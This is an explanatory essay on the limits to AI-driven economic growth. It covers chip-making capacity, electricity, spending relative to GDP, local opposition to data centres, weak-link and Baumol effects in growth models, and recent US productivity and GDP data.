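Making more wafers takes more lithography machines, which print the circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced kind, which use extreme ultraviolet light, and it sold 17 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Rekordot döntött az ASML 2026 harmadik negyedévében* (2026). *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that ASML had planned to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and perhaps by another 30% in 2028. The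 company now expects to fall short of demand in both years and is looking for ways to expand further, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026).

Two annual increases of 30% would raise ASML's output by 69%, but at their recent pace, sales of AI computing would rise more than sixfold over the same two years. The machines ASML has already delivered will keep working, so chip production can grow faster than ASML's output might suggest. Still, most of a sixfold rise would have to come from better chips and from wafers that now go into other products. Lithography is therefore likely to slow growth in the late 2020s, even if the memory shortage ends on time.

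### Electricity and grid connections

AI data centres had about 30 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. If they ran at full power all year, they would use about 263 terawatt-hours. All the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, and Sharma cites an International Energy Agency projection that this will reach 945 by 2030.

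Epoch AI estimates that the stock of AI computing roughly tripled in 2025. Chips were getting about 40% more efficient each year, so AI's power needs must have about doubled. If they kept doubling every year, they would reach 960 gigawatts by the end of 2030. Running at full power, AI would then use nearly nine times as much electricity as the projection gives for all data centres. Either AI's growth slows sharply before then, or the projection is far too low.

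Forethought suggests that AI could eventually use 10% to 30% of the world's current electricity. The world uses about 30,000 terawatt-hours a year, so that would be 11 to 34 times what AI data centres could use at the end of 2025. If that capacity doubled every year, it would reach the limit between 2029 and 2031. Growth beyond that would depend on adding power stations as quickly as data centres.

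Local shortages could come sooner. Even if a country generates enough electricity, a large data centre needs a strong connection to the grid, and the utility may have to build new lines and substations first. Stargate, a group of data centres for OpenAI, is planned to exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029, but only 0.3 gigawatts were running by April 2026.

Companies can reduce the delay by building power stations next to their data centres, though Epoch AI notes that getting much more power this way takes three to five years of planning. They can also spread one training run over many sites. Epoch AI has sketched a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, each of which would need less than a gigawatt.

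Companies can afford these solutions. Ho and colleagues calculate that a $30,000 H100 chip uses about $3,000 of electricity in five years, so doubling the price of electricity would raise the combined cost by only 9%. This supports Epoch AI's view that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Utilities would still need time to build power lines, but companies' ability to pay makes a long-lasting shortage less likely.

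### Spending can't outgrow the economy for long

Suppose a country spends 1% of its GDP on AI computing and this spending triples every year. If GDP stays constant, spending reaches 3% of GDP after one year, 9% after two, 27% after three and 81% after four. It exceeds GDP about two months later. The table shows how long this takes if spending grows more slowly.

| Yearly growth in spending | Years from 1% to 10% of GDP | Years from 1% to 100% of GDP |
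|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 5.7 | 11.4 |
| 2 times | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 3 times | 2.1 | 4.2 |

The real limit must come well before 100% of GDP, because people also need food, housing and everything else. Faster economic growth would delay it only a little. Even if GDP grew by 30% a year, spending that kept tripling would reach 100% of GDP after about five and a half years.

Spending is still far from that limit. Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in its latest quarter, double that of a year earlier, Xinhua reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). At that pace, a full year's revenue would be less than half a per cent of world output. If revenue kept doubling every year, it would pass today's world output in about eight years, so the doubling must stop before then.

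AI companies may run short of money before the economy does. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports revenue of $17 billion, about 12 times that of a year earlier, and an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic has also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing. At its third-quarter pace, the company would take 13 years to bring in that much revenue. It can meet these commitments only if its sales keep growing fast or investors keep lending it money.

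80,000 Hours reports that AI companies' revenues have so far grown four- to fivefold a year, slightly faster than their computing power. While that continues, revenue from each generation of chips can help pay for a larger one. This expansion stops when an extra chip earns less than it costs. That could happen long before AI takes up a large share of GDP if customers run out of profitable uses for it.

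Computing power can grow faster than spending because each dollar buys more of it over time. *From AGI to ASI* attributes the past decade's growth to a 1.5-fold yearly improvement in hardware per dollar, a 2.5-fold rise in investment and a threefold gain in algorithms, which together make about 11-fold a year. If investment stopped rising, better hardware and algorithms would still provide growth of about 4.5-fold a year. However, Cunningham and colleagues point out that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growth in computing, so it might slow too.

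If chips kept getting cheaper, electricity would eventually become the main cost of computing. Even if an H100 were free, running it for five years would still take $3,000 of electricity, about a tenth of the present total cost. After that, computing could get cheaper only through cheaper electricity or more efficient chips, and there is a limit to how efficient current chip technology can get.

### Votes, export controls and voluntary delays

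People can also decide to slow the loop. On 3 November 2026, US voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites a count of 41 measures to restrict construction in 10 states. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

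A restriction in one town may only delay a project and move it to another town. It matters more if the town had a good grid connection, since those are scarce, or if whole states adopt similar restrictions. The votes also suggest that opposition may grow along with the industry, because every new gigawatt has to be built near people.

National rules can shift computing power between countries without reducing the world total by much. When the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China after 2024, American chip designers took nearly all the supply within a year.

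AI companies can also slow themselves down. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues. The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

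So small an effect is likely because other developers carry on and Anthropic's researchers keep finding improvements for the postponed run. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they become about 14% more efficient in six weeks, which makes up for some of the lost time. A pause that covered every leading developer and stopped their experiments would slow the loop far more. *From AGI to ASI* lists deliberate slowdown among the possible bottlenecks, but warns that commercial pressure and competition between countries may override it.

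### Can AI loosen the limits?

AI can already get more work out of the same chips. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6-fold. Better use of each unit of computing must account for the remaining factor of about 1.8. AI systems that write faster code for chips, such as AlphaEvolve, contribute to gains of this kind.

Efficiency doesn't necessarily reduce the demand for chips and power, though, so power can remain scarce even as the loop gets more computing from each watt. *Photons = Tokens* argues that each tenfold fall in the price of AI output has increased its use more than tenfold, so total energy use has risen. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, appears to be growing much faster than supply.

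New kinds of chip could ease the physical limits. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes brain-inspired designs that keep memory close to the calculations and send signals only when needed, which would reduce the energy needed to move data. AI could help design such chips and their software. Manufacturers would still have to produce the chips, and the chips would have to beat conventional AI chips, which improve every year.

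AI could also help with the slow physical work. 80,000 Hours expects AI companies to assign their AI workers to chip production, and later to use robots to build factories and solar panels. If that succeeds, most of the shortages described here become temporary. But the robots have to be good enough before a shortage of chips, power or money slows the investment needed to develop them. A company that develops such robots in 2029 would still rely on power stations and chip factories that people started building several years earlier.

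## Why might fast progress in computing leave the whole economy growing slowly?

Almost everything people buy takes some work that computers don't do. Once computing is plentiful, this slower work becomes the weak link that limits how much the economy can produce. Jones points out that a computer can invert a matrix (a standard calculation on a table of numbers) almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

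The idea is older than the current debate about AI. Jones (2007), in *The Weak Link Theory of Economic Development*, used it to help explain why incomes in the richest countries are more than 50 times those in the poorest. A factory with excellent machines but unreliable electricity produces very little, and better machines won't help much.

### What unlimited software would add

Software makes up about 2% of the US economy. Suppose AI made it free and unlimited. The gain depends on the elasticity of substitution between software and everything else. The arithmetic is simplest when the elasticity is one half. Let S be the quantity of software and R the quantity of everything else, both starting at 1. Total output is then

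Y = 1 / (0.02/S + 0.98/R)

Doubling the software raises output to 1/0.99, a gain of about 1%. A thousand times as much software raises it to about 1/0.98, a gain of about 2%, and even an infinite amount adds almost nothing more. The first doubling therefore brings about half of the total gain possible from software, by the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law.

Jones and Tonetti derive a general formula for other elasticities. If tasks worth a share s of the economy become unlimited and the elasticity is σ, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)). The table shows that factor.

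| Share of the economy that becomes unlimited | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% (cognitive work) | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

The second row is their rough allowance for everything a remote worker could do on a computer, which is half of all labour income. For the third row, Conversable Economist reports that Jones's published article gives a gain of 19%, which matches an elasticity of 0.2. At an elasticity of 1 or more, no task is essential, and an infinite amount of any one task would make output infinite.

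The formula holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so workers replaced by AI add nothing to output elsewhere. This makes little difference for software but a lot for cognitive work. If all the replaced workers moved into the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the gain at an elasticity of 0.3 would be about 48% instead of 19%. An accountant would need time to become an electrician, so the actual gain would probably start near 19% and rise as people retrained.

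### Baumol's effect

In the software example, people get twice as much software at about a quarter of the price, so they spend about half as much on it. In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol described the opposite effect in activities where productivity grows slowly. Performing a string quartet takes four players as long as it did in Beethoven's day, but musicians' pay has to keep up with pay in jobs where productivity has risen sharply. Concerts therefore get more expensive compared with manufactured goods, and spending shifts towards things that improve slowly.

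An input's contribution to economic growth is roughly its share of spending times its own growth rate. An input that grows by 40% a year and accounts for 4% of spending adds about 1.6 percentage points to economic growth. If its share falls to 1%, the same 40% growth adds only 0.4 points.

The record for computers fits this pattern. Jones and Tonetti report that computers' share of business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the internet boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, even though computing power kept growing enormously. The figures come from a 2024 data release, so they miss most of the recent spending on AI, which may have pushed the share up again. A temporary rise would prove little, since the share also rose temporarily in the late 1990s. But if it kept rising for a decade or two while computing kept getting cheaper, it would be hard to argue that computing and other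 inputs are poor substitutes.

The same thing can happen inside a single job. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them, and they earn more. Jones attributes this to radiologists' other tasks, which become more valuable when reading scans takes less time.

### Acemoglu's 0.66%

The best-known low estimate of AI's economic effect comes from a calculation much like the one for software. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2024) uses Hulten's theorem, which holds that an economy's productivity gain is roughly the share of tasks affected times the average saving on those tasks. According to an article in Fortune (2024), Acemoglu estimated that AI would meaningfully affect 4.6% of US tasks within ten years, with an average productivity gain of 14%. Multiplying these figures gives about 0.64%, close to the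 published maximum of 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

Economists have since disputed both inputs. Aghion and Bunel estimated in 2024 that the gain would be 0.7 points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's figure. *AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's inputs with data on how people used Anthropic's Claude in late 2025. Acemoglu started with tasks that account for about 19% of wages and assumed that companies would find AI worth paying for in only a quarter of them. The tasks in the Claude data account for a similar share of wages, but that share doesn't have to be reduced because people already use AI for them. The speedups are also larger, at 9- to 12-fold, compared with 1.2- to 1.6-fold in the experiments from 2022 and 2023. These inputs give an estimate of 1.8 points a year, or 0.7 to 1.2 after adjustments.

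The bigger disagreement is over how many tasks AI affects. If AI made the original 4.6% of tasks free, Hulten's theorem would still give a gain of only 4.6% over ten years. With 19% of tasks and savings of 90%, it gives about 17%, or 1.6 percentage points a year. The large speedups are also somewhat doubtful because they come from tasks that people chose to give to Claude, and saving time on a task isn't worth much if nobody would have paid to have it done the slow way.

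Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) also projects a modest effect, with AI raising GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. Growth returns to its old trend once companies have adopted AI, except for a lasting increase of 0.04 percentage points because spending shifts towards faster-growing industries.

An estimate of this kind adds up what AI saves on a list of tasks. It can be right about the next ten years and still be of little use for understanding the design loop, because it leaves out the possibility that AI invents things faster or that a richer economy pays for more AI.

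### How much of past growth came from automation

In Jones and Tonetti's model, more tasks become automated over time. People or machines can do each task, and a company switches to machines when they become cheaper. The two cost the same at the moment of the switch, so switching saves nothing at first. The benefit comes afterwards, because machines keep improving quickly and people don't. A graduate today is probably not much better at inverting a matrix by hand than a graduate was in 1950.

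They find that in American private business between 1950 and 2023, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. Machines earned about 35% of business income, so this advantage added about 1.3 points a year to total factor productivity (TFP) growth. Everything else combined, including improvements in people, subtracted about 0.1 points, so TFP grew 1.2% a year.

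They then calculate that at least 87% of TFP growth would have disappeared if machines had improved just as fast but had never taken on a new task after 1950. The reason is Baumol's effect. Without new tasks, the machines' share of income would have fallen to almost zero instead of rising to 42%, so their rapid improvement would have added less and less to growth. For industries where the calculation allows no new tasks after 1987, the loss is 57% of TFP growth in motor vehicles, 50% in retail and 20% in computer manufacturing. So improvements in computers and other machines drove past growth mainly because people kept finding new tasks for them.

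The estimates have changed considerably between versions of the paper. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk in February, attributes around half of past growth to automation. In an earlier abstract, Jones and Tonetti wrote that machines improved at least 5 points faster than people across industries, compared with at least 3 in the March version, though the abstract defined the gap slightly differently.

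### Slow growth or a runaway economy by 2060

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. New ideas improve machines, which then take over more tasks in both production and research. The economy grows as a result, and this growth pays for more ideas. The table shows their two main scenarios from March 2026.

| | AI continues past trends | The whole economy behaves like the computer industry |
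|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly advantage over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Remaining human tasks automated each year, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Growth in income per person | 2.5% by 2075 | Nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Runaway growth | None | Around 2060 |

In the first scenario, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%. In the second, income becomes infinite unless people must always do some essential tasks. The second scenario starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the usual pace, so its dates are best read as years after the economy starts to behave like the computer industry, if it ever does. Weak links delay infinite income to about 40 years after the start, compared with about 23 years for an ordinary hyperbola with the same starting growth and strength of feedback.

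The newest figures are higher. In slides from May 2026, Jones adds about 0.1 points to growth in the first scenario and calls the second "Moore's Law Everywhere". *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a July critique by Bayesian Investor, reports that growth in the second scenario now reaches 13% by 2040 and gives the elasticity as 0.2, down from 0.3 in March.

Even in the slow scenario, growth eventually becomes fast. The strength of the feedback, which Jones and Tonetti write as Φ, is 0.95 in the March version. With the population growing by 1% a year, income per person eventually grows at Φ/(1 − Φ) per cent a year, or 19%. With Φ at 0.90 the eventual rate would be 9%, and at 1 or above growth would accelerate without limit. Nobody can measure the feedback precisely enough to distinguish these cases. The model's projections for the next few decades are still similar across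 them, because the growth rate changes very slowly when Φ is this close to 1.

### A chatbot's history of automation

The elasticity of 0.3 has reasonable support. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of earlier research that put the elasticity between machines and labour, or how easily one replaces the other, at 0.3, and newer studies that range from 0.4 to 0.7. Those estimates should overstate the elasticity between tasks, since they include the effect of companies giving machines new tasks. But at an elasticity of 0.5, freezing automation in 1950 would have removed 134% of TFP growth, so productivity would have fallen for 73 years while machines kept improving. This seems unlikely, which suggests that at least one of the other inputs is wrong.

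The weakest input is probably the history of automation. No official statistics record which tasks machines have taken over, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate it. The tool listed essential tasks in each industry that people could in principle do and that already existed decades ago, then estimated how much of each task was automated in various years. Jones and Tonetti averaged the answers. For private business, the automated share rises from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

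Jones and Tonetti themselves call this measurement "heroic". A language model can look up when farmers bought combine harvesters, but it has little evidence for judging whether managing a car factory was 10% or 20% automated in 1977. Under the published instructions for the car industry, the model must also consider what fraction of farms had automated each task, presumably a leftover from the agriculture version.

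The results are sensitive to errors in these dates. If the true automation rate were half of ChatGPT's estimate, the machines' advantage in private business would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Almost all past growth would then have come from other sources, and the minimum loss from freezing automation would be close to zero. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to measure how consistent the answers are. That would help, but the answers could be consistently wrong. Historians of a few industries could check a sample of the dates.

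### Could machines take over the remaining tasks much sooner?

Critics mostly accept that weak links slow growth, but they expect AI to remove them faster than in the past. At the historical rate of automation, people would still do 14% of tasks in 2040, down from 19% in 2023. For that share to fall to 1% by then, automation would have to proceed about ten times as fast as it has since 1950.

Bayesian Investor expects something like this, because general-purpose robots could match a typical worker by around 2030. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people will keep doing for decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a dementia patient through a confused night. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and that by 2040 the economy will be growing by at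 least 30% a year. On this view, the historical automation rate is out of date because earlier machines each did one job, whereas an AI system can apply what it learns in one job to many others. The historical data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show such a change.

That is a good reason not to simply extrapolate the old rate. The case for robots is weaker, though, because it assumes that rapid gains on computer-based tasks will carry over to physical ones. Bayesian Investor cites robots that learn delicate movements as evidence that software can make up for clumsy hardware. Jones's counterexample is self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 desert race for driverless vehicles, even though driving is a single task with clear rules and enormous amounts of data, and companies had strong reasons to automate it quickly.

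Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that little about the model is specific to AI. A growth economist could have built it ten years ago. Coey lists several things it leaves out, including AI that improves AI in particular, and digital workers that companies can create by investing in them. Adding digital workers might change less than it seems, since the model already lets machines replace people completely at any task they do cheaply enough. The effect depends on how many tasks the digital workers can do.

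Coey's point about the direction of research is harder to dismiss. In the model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks together, whereas real companies can aim their research at the bottlenecks. Baumol's effect strengthens the incentive to do so, because the slowest tasks take up a growing share of costs. If most of a hospital's budget goes on nursing, an inventor can make more money from a nursing robot than from a faster scanner. But this incentive existed throughout the 20th century too, so the historical automation rate already includes much of its effect. It would speed up automation only if AI made research on the bottlenecks more productive than it used to be. Coey accepts that such extensions to the model are far easier to suggest than to build.

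Forecasts of AI progress are not enough to predict how fast the economy will grow. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) find in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts disagree about the economic outlook mainly because they expect different effects from highly capable AI, and less because they expect it at different times. Two economists can therefore agree on what AI will be able to do in 2035 and still predict very different growth.

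### How fast would automation have to be?

The 13% threshold for explosive growth does not account for weak links, but Davidson and colleagues argue that fast enough automation can make up for them. If the set of automated tasks stayed fixed, each additional AI worker would be worth less than the last, and growth would slow. As long as AI keeps taking over new tasks, the additional workers have valuable work to do.

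A simplified version of Jones and Tonetti's model gives a rough idea of the speed this requires. Suppose all machines are equally good at the automated tasks and all people are equally good at the human ones. Once machines do most tasks, their share of income stays constant if the fraction of tasks left to people shrinks at 1 − σ times the rate at which machine work grows relative to human work. The table converts this relationship into yearly percentages.

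| Yearly growth of machine work relative to human work | Yearly fall in human tasks if σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 5% | 2% |
| 40% | 21% | 15% | 7% |
| 100% | 38% | 29% | 13% |

With an elasticity of 0.3 and machine work doubling every year, AI would have to take over 38% of the remaining human tasks each year to keep the machines' share of income from falling, compared with 1.7% in the past. Growth can accelerate for a while with slower automation, because that share may start well above the threshold for explosive growth and only has to stay above it. But as growth accelerates, machine work multiplies faster, so automation has to speed up too. A general-purpose AI system that learns many jobs at once might automate them quickly enough for a few years, but a separate research project for each job would almost certainly be too slow.

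If machines can never do some tasks, growth must eventually stop accelerating. Suppose machines do unlimited amounts of everything except 5% of tasks. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, output rises 3.6-fold and then grows only as fast as people improve at those remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti put that rate at 0.5% a year, a quarter of today's growth rate. In their scenario based on past trends, an economy with 3% of its tasks permanently human looks the same as a fully automated one for the next 75 years, so growth statistics wouldn't reveal the limit until long after planners needed to know about it.

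Growth also depends on which tasks still need humans. Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone might not. If chip factories always needed human technicians, the number of technicians would limit how many chips the world could make. Professional sport will probably always need human players, but chip production doesn't depend on sport. If the only remaining human tasks were like this, the design loop could keep accelerating while people spent a growing share of their income on the few things that only other people can provide. Measured economic growth could then slow down even as the supply of machines grew rapidly.

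## Do economic data show growth speeding up yet?

Economic data do not clearly show growth speeding up yet. The US economy grew quickly in the third quarter of 2026, but over the past year output per hour has risen only slightly faster than its average rate since 1947. Economists have misread such data before, though, because the previous wave of computing took decades to show up in the statistics.

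### The computer revival of 1995 to 2004

American companies bought computers throughout the 1970s and 1980s, but productivity growth stayed low. The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Commentators now apply his remark to AI, according to *Why AI is raising worker productivity*.

Productivity growth roughly doubled starting around 1995. To find out how much of the rise came from computers, economists used growth accounting, the method behind TFP estimates. This method weights the growth of each input by its share of income. Economists can also split TFP by industry to see how much of the gain came from making better computers.

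Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel estimated in 2000 that making and using information technology explained about two-thirds of the speedup between the first and second halves of the 1990s. In 2013 they and David Byrne published figures for a longer period.

| Period | Yearly growth in output per hour | Points from using information technology | Points from making it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–1995 | 1.6% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
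| 1995–2004 | 3.1% | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 2004–2012 | 1.6% | 0.4 | 0.3 |

On these figures, information technology explains about half of the rise and slightly more than half of the later fall. Dale Jorgenson and two colleagues likewise found that information technology mattered less after the dot-com crash of 2000. The slowdown began before the financial crisis of 2008.

The last computer boom brought nine years of faster productivity growth, which left output per hour about 14% higher than it would otherwise have been. Growth then returned to its old rate. AI could have the same effect, so a few years of 3% productivity growth would be valuable but wouldn't show that growth was going to keep accelerating.

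### Nordhaus's six tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021), first circulated in 2015, the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of runaway growth in US data. He set the threshold at output growth of 20% a year.

The tests come from a model in which companies can easily replace labour with information capital, such as computers and software. In *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes a typical simulation in which the amount of labour is constant, capital gets 10% more productive every year, and the elasticity of substitution is 1.25. Growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes, because capital earns a rising share of income. A 10% improvement in capital adds about 3.3 percentage points to growth when capital earns a third of income, but 8 points when it earns 80%.

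Capital's share rises only if the elasticity is above 1. The table starts with a share of one-third and shows how that share changes as effective capital per worker keeps doubling. Effective capital counts both the number of machines and how productive they are.

| Doublings of effective capital per worker | Capital's share if elasticity is 0.8 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
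| 5 | 17% | 33% | 50% |
| 10 | 8% | 33% | 67% |
| 15 | 4% | 33% | 80% |

In Nordhaus's numerical example, growth begins to accelerate once capital's share passes 80%. Fifteen doublings at 10% a year take 109 years. Companies would also buy more machines, which would shorten that time, but this kind of acceleration starts slowly even with a favourable elasticity.

Nordhaus then checked six predictions against data that mostly ended between 2012 and 2014.

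| Sign that runaway growth is approaching | Result |
|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth is accelerating | No |
| Capital earns a rising share of income | Yes, but over a century away at that pace |
| The capital stock is growing ever faster relative to output | No |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Yes, but over a century away at that pace |
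| TFP is speeding up outside the computer industry | No |

The last test addresses a common complaint that official statistics miss much of the improvement in computers. If they did, the missing gains should appear as unexplained productivity growth in the industries that use computers, but Nordhaus found no broad sign of that. He concluded that the singularity "is not near".

Hanson objects to the model's main assumption because the best estimates put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour below 1. With an elasticity of 0.8, better machines would make capital's share shrink, and growth wouldn't accelerate. But Hanson adds that many other models of a singularity are possible. In Jones and Tonetti's model, for example, growth can accelerate with a much lower elasticity if machines keep taking over new tasks. A commenter in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?*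 also objects that Nordhaus relies on a fairly small amount of short-term data and a model with very strong assumptions about technological change.

### How much growth comes from building data centres?

US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026 (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). The economy grew by about 1.1% in those three months, and would grow by 4.3% if it kept up that pace for a year, which it rarely does. The annual rate was 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025 and 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Output in the nonfarm business sector, which covers most of the private economy, rose by 2.6% over the year to the third quarter (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026, *Productivity and Costs*).

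Part of the recent growth comes from the AI boom. Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, reports a first estimate that investment in information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in that quarter. But building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not the centre ever makes anyone more productive.

Much of that equipment comes from abroad, and GDP counts only what a country produces. If an American company imports a $30,000 chip, statisticians add $30,000 to investment and subtract $30,000 for the import, so the purchase adds nothing to US GDP. Imports rose from about 70% of US purchases of high-tech equipment before 2019 to almost 100% by 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* (2026). Imports minus exports doubled from about 30% of purchases to 60%.

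Leaving out imports can make investment's contribution to growth look much larger than it is. Fortune (2025) reported a calculation by the economist Jason Furman that US growth in the first half of 2025 would have been only 0.1% a year without investment in data centres and information technology. That calculation removed the investment but not the imports that came with it. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates a much smaller contribution, using a simulation with the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy.

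By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumes that 75% of the extra spending went on imports, which leaves about 0.3% of GDP for American producers. In the simulation, which also includes higher interest rates and other knock-on effects, the buildout likewise raised the level of GDP by about 0.3% in a little over two years, or just over a tenth of a percentage point a year. Adding the effect of the boom in share prices, which encourages people to spend, brings the total to 0.6%.

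AI investment's effect on growth varies a lot from quarter to quarter. In late 2025 imports cancelled most of the boost, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds much the same for the third quarter of 2026, when imports of computers and chips subtracted about as much from growth as investment in computers and software added. That comparison leaves out data-centre construction, most of which is local work.

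The boom also makes other investment more expensive because the extra demand pushes up interest rates, which hurts housing and other construction. Furman reports that spending on non-residential buildings, apart from data centres and power, fell by 13% over the past year after adjusting for costs. Factory construction fell by 22%.

### Has AI made workers more productive?

Output per hour is a better place to look for gains from using AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that it rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*), then raised the estimate to 2.4% in December.

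| Period | Yearly growth in output per hour |
|---|---|
| 1947–2026 | 2.2% |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% |
| 2019–2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

Productivity growth has clearly recovered from the slow 2010s but is still well below its 1995 to 2004 rate. In the third quarter alone, productivity rose at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020. But hours worked didn't change that quarter while demand surged, and companies can often meet a sudden rise in demand by working their existing staff and machines harder.

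Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, conclude that AI has had little effect on national productivity so far and that the recent pickup mostly began before generative AI spread, though they expect large and lasting gains later. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, originally agreed that the gains weren't yet visible, but changed position in March 2026 after a large upward revision to the data. Furman sees a small increase, visible "if you squint". Most of the disagreement is over a few tenths of a percentage point, which these data can't settle.

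The most encouraging figure is for companies outside finance, whose output per hour rose by 5.0% over the year. But statisticians build this series largely from companies' incomes, and profits per unit of output rose by 18.7%, so higher profits may explain part of the gain. Productivity in manufacturing fell by 0.1%.

AI can't raise national productivity much until companies use it for a large part of their work. A survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, run between November 2025 and January 2026, found that 69% of businesses used AI, according to the American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen 2026) reports only about 18% at the end of 2025, based on a Census Bureau survey of US firms. The surveys cover different mixes of firms and ask different questions, so both could be right. Very small firms, which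 are the majority of US businesses, may account for much of the gap between the two figures.

Neither percentage shows how much a company uses AI. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at US firms for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and found that use was "widespread but shallow". Measured productivity gains were smaller than those the executives reported. The gains seemed to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. This is a little encouraging for the design loop, which depends on AI producing new ideas as well as saving labour.

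Even large savings on individual tasks may not raise a company's total output, especially if slower tasks limit it. Rinehart (2026) told a US Senate committee that the gains also depend on complementary investments, which companies make at different speeds.

### Nordhaus's tests with newer data

Nordhaus's test based on capital's share of income now looks more favourable to acceleration. In the third quarter of 2026, workers received 52.7% of business output in pay and benefits, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The other 47.3% went to capital, broadly defined to include profits. According to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, capital's share was rising by about half a percentage point a year in Nordhaus's data. At that pace, it would take another 65 years to reach 80%.

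A falling labour share is also weak evidence on its own. The share would fall if machines were replacing workers, but it also falls when companies with little competition raise their prices, or when a chip shortage makes chip makers unusually profitable. The surge in profits suggests that at least some of the recent fall comes from one of these other causes.

Information capital has probably changed the most. Furman puts spending on data centres, computers and communications equipment at about 2.5% of GDP, while all other private investment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. This equipment therefore accounts for about 13% of private investment. Its share of the total capital stock must be lower, because chips wear out or become obsolete much faster than buildings. But spending is growing so quickly that Nordhaus's estimate that this test would take more than a century to meet is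 probably out of date.

The other results are less encouraging. The elasticity of substitution still appears to be below 1. Productivity growth is higher than in the 2010s, but it isn't rising steadily. Overall business investment has reached its highest share of GDP since 1982, which could eventually raise the capital stock relative to output, but one category accounts for the increase.

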